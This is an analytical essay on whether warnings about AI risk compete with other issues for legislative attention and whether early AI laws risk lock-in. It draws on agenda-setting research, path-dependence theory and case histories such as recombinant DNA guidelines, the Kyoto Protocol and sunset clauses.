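*P* is the share of the public that names the issue as the country's most important problem, and *M* is the number of news stories about it. *Qᵢ* is the share that names a rival issue *i*, and *Nᵢ* is the number of stories about that rival. The values on the right side of the equation are from the previous week, and the constants *b* and *c* measure how strongly news shifts people between issues. The first sum is recruitment, in which stories about the issue draw people from its rivals. The second is defection, in which stories about rivals draw people away. Stories about the budget deficit will therefore recruit more people from the war when 40% of the public names the war than when 5% does.

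Zhu applied the model to the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. The data came from sixteen national polls, the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news on three networks. News about the deficit drew public attention away from the war, and news about the war drew it away from the deficit, with similar strength (coefficients of about 0.53 and 0.47). The war gained attention after the invasion and again as allied forces built up in the Gulf. The deficit gained attention around the federal government shutdown of October 1990.

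The recession did not fit the model. News about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, and both effects were statistically clear. Zhu attributes them to reporters speculating about economic damage. News about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but those effects could have been due to chance. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically clear.

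The polls may also exaggerate competition. When a pollster asks people to name the most important problem, someone who switches their answer from the deficit to a war is no longer counted as worried about the deficit, even if it worries them as much as before. Zhu notes that people who can name as many problems as they like still name only four or five on average. The three issues accounted for only 40% of poll answers, and Zhu had to estimate public opinion for the weeks without a poll.

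*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu 2022) later examined Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 with a method that allowed for issues that help each other or do not interact. It found mostly competition, and the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over the period. But Gallup asked the same question about the most important problem, so the same doubt applies.

Parts of the same issue can also compete for attention. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park followed Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the South Korean ferry Sewol sank in 2014. They found that attention to the ferry's owner and attention to the government, both targets of blame, displaced each other, and that the pattern was similar in outlets with different politics. Something like this could happen in a debate on AI if anger at one company or at China drew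 attention away from questions about the technology itself.

### Worry and attention during COVID-19

Psychologists have similarly proposed that people have limited emotional resources, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. Marasco (2023) traces this *finite pool of worry* hypothesis to work published in 1997 and 2004. Researchers could use COVID-19 to test it on climate change because a loss of interest in the climate did not cause the pandemic.

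In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested that hypothesis and a second one, the *finite pool of attention*, in which attending to one threat reduces attention to others. They used surveys, Twitter messages and news from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They confirmed this in a large American sample that they followed over time.

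*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. Attention to terrorism fell, while attention to the economy and unemployment rose. A pandemic most obviously affects these last two subjects, so a new issue seems to draw attention away from unrelated issues and towards related ones.

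For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and also found little sign that their concern about the climate had diminished. Respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from nearly 24 million tweets about climate change between 2018 and 2022. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) reports that these tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after accounting for media coverage, natural disasters and major political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. The finding is compatible with the surveys if the people most worried about the climate posted about it less. People choose what to tweet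 about each day, so the tone of their tweets may partly measure attention.

CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. A long loss of attention might therefore eventually reduce worry as well. The British survey cannot rule this out, because it was taken in June 2020, only a few months into the pandemic.

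Legislators need time as well as concern to act on a warning. A senator can worry about AI and a banking crisis at once but cannot chair hearings on both in the same morning. The finding that attention is limited therefore matters more for early warnings than the finding that people can worry about several issues at once.

### What economic crises did to other issues in parliaments

Studies of the eurozone debt crisis count what members of parliament did. In Italy, members submitted 1,123 bills between 2008 and 2013. As the crisis worsened, bills on the economy became increasingly likely to enter the legislative agenda, and they displaced bills on other topics. Part of this shift may reflect the programme of the new government that took office in November 2011, though the crisis had helped bring that government to power.

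Parliamentary questions show less displacement. Borghetto and Russo, in *The determinants of party issue attention in times of crisis*, classified about 10,000 oral questions from Italy, Portugal and Spain between 2003 and 2014. As economic conditions worsened, citizens' current priorities had more influence on what parties asked about, but there was no clear evidence that parties paid less attention to the issues they had promised to pursue. Local matters may have been easier to put aside. In more than 12,000 questions asked between 2006 and 2019, Greek members were less likely to raise constituency matters when the economy was doing badly.

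Different rules usually make some parliamentary activities slower to respond to events than others. *Under pressure* argues that a crisis can concentrate even the slower ones on a single subject. The article compares written questions in Italy with oral questions that get an immediate answer, over twenty years that included economic, migration and pandemic crises.

A crisis probably displaces bills more than questions because a question takes minutes, while a bill needs committee and floor time. If a recession or war began in 2027, members of Congress could probably keep asking about AI but would find it much harder to pass a law on it. This is an inference from southern European parliaments in an unusually severe crisis, so a milder crisis might displace very little.

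### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In the spring of 2023, prominent researchers and company heads warned that AI could cause human extinction. Critics replied that these warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

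Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also did not want speculative predictions to crowd out nearer problems. The UK House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears about threats to human existence distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that for talk of extinction to draw attention from present harms, it would first have to cause something else that does so, such as more investment in AI or more prominence for technology executives. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms, as could abstract talk about future systems that plays those harms down.

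Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes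 were within ten years and how large the impact would be, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
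| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. The published figures for that study imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with at most a small distraction effect. In the first study, reading about extinction even increased concern about AI's capability to do immediate harm. In the third, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

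This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but it doesn't test months of coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, because they could rate every one a ten. Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested something close to the finite pool of worry, and like most of the climate surveys they found no such limit. A committee, by contrast, has to trade one subject for another when it sets its calendar. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set agendas, allocate funding and direct regulators' attention.

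Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for signs that extinction warnings had distracted institutions and the public from other AI issues since the spring. The researcher's own views were closer to those of people worried about extinction. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a grant worth about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant. Several critics of extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

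The indicators were mixed. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, although the organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle present harms. A simple statistical model of Google searches linked more interest in extinction risk to somewhat less interest in copyright and more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The researcher considered each indicator weak evidence.

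The main problem is that ChatGPT had greatly increased interest in all AI issues, so present harms could have gained attention but still received less than they would have without the warnings about extinction. The indicators make a large loss of attention unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Even clear evidence of displacement would not settle whether it was a mistake, because people who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about what counts as a distraction. If extinction is a serious possibility, it may deserve time that legislators would otherwise spend on copyright, but if it is far-fetched, even one hearing on it is arguably too many.

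### From a new agency to competition with China

Hearings give more direct evidence of which issues displace others in a legislature. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) describes an analysis of 28 congressional hearings on AI held that year. Early in the year, lawmakers played deepfake audio clips and talked about creating a federal agency for AI. By the end, they were examining specific harms and how to regulate AI within each sector. Republicans were far more likely to raise competition with China, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour.

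The 2023 shift looks more like lawmakers redefining the issue than another issue crowding it out. They were still discussing AI's harms but had moved from the idea of a new regulator to a different institutional response. The corporate partners of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, have an interest in presenting that move as a sign that Congress was learning.

The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the first "Oversight of AI" hearing, held on 16 May 2023, with the Senate Commerce Committee's "Winning the AI Race" hearing of 8 May 2025. Senators and witnesses at the first hearing discussed licences, audits and a new regulator. At the second, Ted Cruz and other senators talked about beating China and the burden of European and state rules. Sam Altman told the first hearing that Congress should regulate AI, but told the second that requiring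 government approval before release would be "disastrous".

The contrast suits the argument of the article's author, who had testified at three hearings on AI and favours light regulation. It also compares different committees, before and after party control changed, so the new subjects may reflect a new chair's choices rather than a lack of time for the old ones. Competition with China was not a new topic either, since Leach found senators already citing it in 2023 as a reason not to slow AI down.

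The dispute over state AI laws is a more plausible case of displacement. Lawmakers, mostly in state legislatures, introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, and Republicans in Congress responded by proposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Members who might have been drafting federal safety rules had to argue over whether states could set their own rules. But the two subjects are hard to separate, because a federal safety law has to settle what happens to state laws. Showing that the dispute crowded out safety would require evidence such as a safety hearing that a committee cancelled to make time for the dispute.

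### The Nvidia hearings of December 2026

In November 2026, the chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to answer questions about how advanced AI chips had reached China. The committees were Foreign Affairs, Intelligence and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). The chairs also wanted to interview Nvidia's top lawyer and hold a hearing with the official in charge of export controls, all in the first three days of December.

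Huang answered questions under oath for nearly twelve hours behind closed doors on 1 December, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He said that Nvidia complied with export laws and that his relationship with a Chinese business executive had not compromised national security. He was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings once his party takes control in January.

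The scandal probably did not push AI safety aside in Congress's last weeks of work, because different committees were handling the two issues. The FRONTIER Act, which would set safety rules for the most capable models, is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so none of the committees questioning Nvidia could have amended it. Trahan and Obernolte had also not yet agreed on the bill's text, which could have delayed it even if there had been no other news.

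The two subjects are more likely to compete when they need the same scarce resource. The three chairs wanted Congress to add four bills on chips and related technology to the annual defence bill, and party leaders can accept only a limited number of contested additions. Leaders also have limited time to negotiate, and reporters covering Nvidia have less time to cover the FRONTIER Act. It would be evidence of crowding out if negotiators dropped a safety measure from the defence bill to make room for chips, or if a chair postponed a markup because of the investigation.

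### When one AI concern carries others with it

The Nvidia hearings could also help AI safety by giving legislators an audience for warnings about AI in general. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, used her opening statement on chip exports to say that Congress must "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She promised to fight for that in the new Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

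In several of the earlier findings, attention to one issue did not reduce attention to another. News about the Gulf War increased concern about the recession, and COVID-19 brought attention to unemployment. Zhu also cites research on news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that the subjects either reinforced one another or had no effect. In the 33 parliaments, speeches on AI and work grew fastest, but the share of speeches on other aspects of AI rose too. That share might have risen further without the debate on work.

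Work on one concern is most likely to help another when the same people can act on both. A staff member who learns about AI chips for an export bill can use that knowledge on a bill about the largest models, and a committee that has investigated one AI company will find it easier to investigate the next. Concerns that call for different laws compete more for legislators' time, especially near the end of a session.

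Legislators can also take up AI because of another concern without taking up the warning about its risks. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the same hearing by calling AI a global race and told senators, "Losing this race is not an option." He and Warren both wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, but only Warren argued for limits on AI development at home.

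## When a first response becomes hard to change

When a legislature turns to other business, its earlier laws stay in force, which does no harm if they work. The fear is that early warnings will lead to a hurried and poor first law that is too hard to replace by the time everyone recognizes its flaws.

### What counts as lock-in

A law can last without being locked in. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and the requirement has survived mainly because most people who consider the alternatives still want it. A first response is locked in only if officials know of a better one that has become hard to adopt, and it matters that the old one came first. If a powerful industry would have obtained the same law at any time, the law is explained by the industry's power rather than the order of events.

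Political scientists often call this "path dependence", but they use the term loosely. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) separates a broad sense, in which earlier events affect later ones, from a narrow sense, in which each step down a path makes the path harder to leave. Nearly everything in politics is path dependent in the broad sense, so he uses the narrow one.

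Even if a law is very hard to change, keeping it may not be a mistake. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised this objection in 1995, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes the dispute that followed. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the path people took is sometimes as good as any other, and that it sometimes turns out worse, but nobody could have known or switching would not be worth the effort. They doubted that people, at least in markets, often pass up a better outcome that they could foresee and that would be worth the effort to reach.

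Whether a change is worthwhile depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better law would save 5 units a year and that switching to it would cost 100 units once. The savings come to 50 over ten years, which doesn't justify switching, but to 150 over thirty years, which does. An official who looks only as far as an election in two years would weigh savings of 10 against the cost of 100.

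Pierson argues that politicians have shorter horizons than investors because voters decide in the short run. In 1981, for example, an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security with David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

### Why early steps can count for more

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied processes with increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. He found that such a process can settle on an inferior option even when everyone chooses rationally. Nobody can predict from supply and demand which option will win, and small policy changes may not displace it.

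Pierson illustrates the logic with a *Pólya urn*. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. When the urn holds *r* red and *b* blue balls, the chance of drawing red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). The expected share of red after the next draw is therefore

*r*/(*r* + *b*) × (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *b* + 1) + *b*/(*r* + *b*) × *r*/(*r* + *b* + 1) = *r*/(*r* + *b*).

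The expected share after the next draw equals the current share. This is true of every later draw too, so the best forecast of the final share is always the current one.

Before the first draw, the forecast is 1/2. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the forecast rises to 2/3, an increase of almost 17 percentage points. In an urn that starts with 50 of each colour, a red first draw raises the forecast only to 51/101, an increase of about half a point.

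Even if the first draw from the small urn is red, blue still has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the majority.

A first federal law on AI would resemble an early draw from the urn because there is little federal practice so far, though states have already passed several hundred AI laws. The comparison is imperfect because legislators have reasons for their choices and can repeal them, whereas in the urn neither colour is better, the draws are random, and nobody can remove balls. The draws also continue while a legislature waits, because companies, courts and standards bodies keep settling how people build and use AI.

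*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how an inferior option can win. In its example, people choose in turn between two techniques. Technique A has a payoff of 10 for its first user and gains one point with every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 but gains three points with every ten. After 90 adoptions, B's payoff would be 31 and A's only 19. But the first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next user, so nobody ever tries B.

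Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. Pierson accepts that this argument has force in markets, but nobody can patent a better way of organising a government and profit from it.

The evidence from technology is also mixed. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat better layouts because typing schools taught it first. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Railway track width is a stronger example. George Stephenson kept the width of the coal tramways he knew, and more than half of the world's railways now use it, although engineers have usually preferred a broader track. A railway that changed its track width without its neighbours could no longer exchange trains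 with them.

### What makes a law costly to change

Arthur listed four sources of increasing returns: high start-up costs, learning by use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. Pierson finds all of them in politics. Suppose a law requires AI developers to publish safety plans. Companies hire people to write the plans, auditors learn to check them, and other states copy the format so that companies can use one plan everywhere. People then expect the format to last and plan around it. Replacing the law, even with a better one, would waste much of this work.

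People who gain from a law also organise to defend it. In 1933, Congress began paying farmers to limit production in response to an economic emergency, and farm subsidies have outlasted it by decades. With AI, the defenders could be auditing firms, or large developers that can afford the paperwork more easily than smaller rivals.

The obstacles in Congress that delay a law also protect it once it passes. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. This protection is partly deliberate. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that politicians make what they create hard to change because opponents may soon be in power, even if this limits their own options too. But unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at the same time. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to metric measures,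 though he thinks such changes are rare where switching is expensive.

An agency or committee in charge of an issue has its own reasons to resist change, since its staff could lose their jobs and its members their jurisdiction. This helps explain why one commission and one joint committee controlled American nuclear power for nearly thirty years.

A definition can outlast the law that introduced it, because drafters like to reuse wording that courts and companies already understand. In 1990, European law defined a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. A new directive in 2001 kept almost the same words. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the definition covered crops made with gene-editing tools that did not exist in 1990, and the European Commission did not propose looser rules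 for many of these crops until 2023. The definition has clearly persisted, but this is only arguably a case of lock-in, because many environmental groups think the definition is the right one.

### The argument in four premises

The theory shows that lock-in is possible. Someone who thinks early warnings are harmful for this reason needs a longer argument:

1. Alerts lead governments to act earlier than they otherwise would.
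2. Governments that act early know too little to act well.
3. What they adopt early stays in place after better options appear.
4. If they had waited, they would have done better later.

All four premises have to be true in the same case. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would hold about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The 70% is only for illustration, but it shows how an argument can be unlikely to hold even when each premise sounds likely.

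Some warnings bring early action, but many do not. The 1974 warning about the ozone layer led to the spray-can ban within four years. President Johnson told Congress in 1965 that burning fossil fuels was adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but governments did not agree on a climate treaty until 1992. The spray-can ban was cheap, which suggests that warnings are most likely to bring early action when acting costs little.

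The second premise has better support. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to deal with digital copying by regulating audio recorders. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. But this was a failure of foresight more than a case of lock-in, because the law stayed on the books and people copied music on computers instead.

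First responses can be poor because of lobbying as well as ignorance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that the first federal rule on tobacco, in 1966, required only a line on cigarette packs stating that smoking "may be hazardous". The Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer two years earlier. The label was weak because tobacco companies lobbied for it and against stronger ones, such as the skull and crossbones in a South Dakota bill. Waiting for more evidence would not have removed their influence.

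The part of a first response that lasts may be the part that few people argued about at the time. Congress strengthened the wording of the original cigarette warning within a few years and again in 1984. But the law that created the warning also barred states from requiring their own on cigarette packs, and that bar is still in force.

The third premise is an empirical claim about how long government measures survive, and political scientists have collected data on it.

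### How long agencies and programmes last

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman asked whether government organisations are immortal. He found that 148 of the 175 US agencies in his 1923 sample, or 85%, still existed in 1973, which seemed to confirm the common belief that agencies never die.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found a much higher rate of termination than Kaufman did. Of the agencies that the US government created after 1946, 62% had ended by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* puts the count from the same research at 251 of 426, or 59%. Kaufman's method probably explains much of the gap. He compared two snapshots fifty years apart, so he missed every agency that began and ended in between, and he sampled only agencies that had already survived until 1923.

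Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency termination, and that the risk rose when an agency's opponents gained power. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, add that creating an agency is risky because it may defy the politicians who set it up or do its work badly. Ending one is irreversible and a replacement is expensive, so in their model politicians watch how an agency performs before they abolish it. The risk to a new agency should therefore rise at first and fall later.

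These figures, like Peters and Hogwood's counts of reorganisations, do not measure how long policies last, a distinction Greasley and Hanretty (2016) also draw. For example, the National Biological Service is among the dead agencies in Lewis's research, but much of its work moved to the US Geological Survey. The data also can't show why an agency survived. It may have lasted because it was useful, because its defenders were strong, or because nobody had thought about it for years.

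Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell came closer to measuring policies in *After Enactment*, published in 2010. They followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that programmes could end or change in size. A programme was more vulnerable when the party balance in Congress differed from the balance when it was created.

Both sets of findings count against the third premise as a general rule. But they are not evidence that governments correct their mistakes, since a new majority may also abolish measures that work.

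A good first response may also fail to last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major American reforms after the public stopped paying attention. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but Congress added tax breaks back over the following years. A 1996 law was meant to wean farmers off subsidies, but emergency payments began two years later, and in 2002 Congress restored much of the old system. These reforms spread their benefits thinly over taxpayers, while organised groups stood to gain a lot from undoing them.

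Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, survived. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines reorganised their networks around the new rules, which soon made the reform hard to reverse. Patashnik's cases suggest that lock-in can protect good policies too. People who want an early AI safety law might reasonably worry less about being unable to change it than about losing it once news coverage fades.

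### Recombinant DNA, where the rules changed quickly

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had yet been harmed. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

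In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines that researchers receiving its money had to follow. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

The guidelines soon looked too strict. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Other researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the viral DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the start of 1979 and several more times after that, until most experiments were exempt.

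The case fits the first two premises, because an alert led to a response within two years and that response rested on limited knowledge. It contradicts the third, because officials revised the response as they learned more. It is also hard to reconcile with the fourth. The researchers learned much of what they needed because the alert had made it urgent to test the danger, and the guidelines let most work continue in the meantime.

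The guidelines were easy to revise, partly because the NIH could amend them without a vote in Congress, which considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Tests took only months and were fairly cheap. The people bound by the rules also wanted them loosened, and many of the NIH's expert advisers came from the same profession. A sceptic could attribute the change to their influence as much as to the evidence.

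Companies and researchers have a reason to collect evidence and press for revision when the rules they work under are too strict, but they benefit from leaving alone rules that are too weak. The early history of recombinant DNA, in which strict rules were loosened, is therefore reassuring evidence that an AI law that demands too much would be corrected, but much weaker evidence that one that demands too little would be.

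### Climate targets, where the design lasted

Climate treaties are a better candidate for lock-in. In the 1992 climate convention, industrialised countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made this approach binding by requiring industrialised countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average between 2008 and 2012. It set no such limits for developing countries, including China. Negotiators borrowed the approach partly from the treaty on the ozone layer.

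The social scientists Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner called on governments to abandon Kyoto in a 2007 *Nature* article. They argued that its designers had copied treaties on ozone, acid rain and nuclear weapons, which dealt with much simpler problems. They wanted the largest emitters to negotiate among themselves, and governments to spend far more on energy research and on adapting to a warmer climate. Japan had proposed another alternative in 1991, in which each country would make a pledge and submit it to international review.

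Governments nevertheless kept trying to extend the Kyoto approach. They failed to agree on a binding successor at Copenhagen in 2009, and in 2012 they agreed on a second round of targets that covered less than 15% of world emissions. In Paris in 2015, they finally adopted a system in which every country sets its own target and updates it every five years. By then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% above their 1990 level.

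The Kyoto Protocol became hard to change for the usual reasons. Nearly two hundred governments made decisions by consensus, so a few could block a new design. Developing countries defended their exemption from binding emissions cuts. The EU had built a carbon market, and companies had invested in projects that earned credits under the protocol's rules. Negotiators had also spent years learning a complicated system, and that knowledge would have been of little use under another treaty.

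A better option may not have been available. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Governments that were unwilling to pay for large emissions cuts might have done as little under Prins and Rayner's plan. The Paris Agreement kept targets and dates, though countries now choose their own, and global emissions have risen since. Kyoto's design probably delayed the search for another by a decade or more, but nobody can measure how much harm the delay did.

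Early warning is also unlikely to have caused the problem. When governments signed the 1992 climate convention, scientists had been warning about carbon dioxide for decades, and the United Nations had a panel assessing the evidence. More years of study would not obviously have led negotiators to a different design.

The two cases differ most clearly in who had to agree to a change. One agency could revise the laboratory guidelines, while a new climate treaty needed the consent of governments with opposed interests. This suggests that a government acting early should care more about how it can amend a measure than about getting every detail right, although two cases chosen for their contrast can't establish a general rule.

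### The positions on timing

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that people still cite in debates on AI. Early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but does not know which changes it will need. Once the harms are clear, the technology has become so embedded that changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge advised governments to choose options that are easy to correct, look actively for errors, and keep the consequences of an error small, rather than simply act early or simply wait.

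His dilemma is about technology becoming hard to change, whereas the fear about early warnings is that rules will. Both can happen, so the best time to act depends partly on which happens faster. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model released for download. Governments therefore have more reason to act early on decisions about release than on many questions about how people use AI.

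*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that early choices create "enduring path dependencies," so policymakers should make them carefully while they can. Its main example is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained after the incident, and the report concludes that the opportunity to secure the internet's foundations had passed.

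The example is about engineering standards, not laws, so it supports Collingridge's point about technology much better than any claim that statutes become fixed. The standards were also less fixed than the example suggests, since engineers later added encryption that now protects most web traffic. If the analogy with AI holds, it supports acting earlier, because without an early rule companies would make their own design choices, and those could become hard to change too.

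Winter and Bullock think that governments are bad at predicting technology and that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". They would put off detailed rules and have governments spend almost without limit on the ability to write good ones later. That means requiring companies to report on their most capable models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, improving security at AI companies and hiring experts. This work has to start early because recruiting specialists and setting up secure channels takes years. Where rules are necessary, they would let agencies update the definitions and would write some rules to take effect only if a specified danger appears.

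They offer little evidence that regulation is unusually hard to change, and Lewis's figures show that agencies, at least, often disappear. Their own proposals would also be first responses, and a testing office would acquire staff, contractors and allies in Congress like any other agency. But their strategy doesn't depend heavily on regulation being hard to change, because being stuck with a useless reporting requirement is far less damaging than being stuck with a harmful ban.

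A serious objection to giving an agency new powers is that it will find reasons to use them. Elected officials would have to supervise it, but Congress has little time for the subject, which is part of why early rules might go uncorrected. If an agency can easily change definitions, a later administration can also weaken them more easily.

Winter and Bullock add that inaction can become hard to change too. Their example is the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. They argue that if it had passed, Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or replace the state laws soon afterwards. The history of cigarette labels also suggests that a first response may be hardest to change when it blocks others from acting.

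Casper and colleagues want early rules that produce evidence, and they consider waiting for more evidence a choice in itself. During the delay, companies gain customers, money and influence, all of which can weaken a later law.

Their argument is strongest where a rule would produce information. It gives less guidance on whether to ban a type of system or require a licence to build one, because a bad ban can do damage even if the government learns from it. Casper and colleagues largely agree with Winter and Bullock on the immediate steps, as both groups want disclosure and independent checks. But Casper and colleagues worry more about a government that waits too long, while Winter and Bullock worry more about one that commits itself too soon.

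### Expiry dates and their weakness

A legislature that wants to act early without committing itself can add a *sunset clause*, which makes a law expire on a set date. Supporters then have to get a renewal past the veto points to keep the law, instead of opponents having to get a repeal past them to end it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has complained that there is no structured method to sunset federal agencies. States have tried one, starting with Colorado, which passed the first general sunset law in 1976. About three dozen states had such a law within five years, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and abolished few important agencies.

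Legislators can also renew a law without reconsidering it. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave sixteen surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. The expiry date made Congress return to the subject, but by then agencies were using the powers and few members wanted to be blamed for removing them.

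Congress can keep a programme running after its authorisation expires by funding it in a spending bill, and it spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on such programmes. Funding cannot keep a ban in force after it expires. The federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, and its supporters could not get it renewed. An AI safety law would be similarly vulnerable if its expiry date fell when AI risk was getting little attention, or after companies had spent years preparing for the renewal vote.

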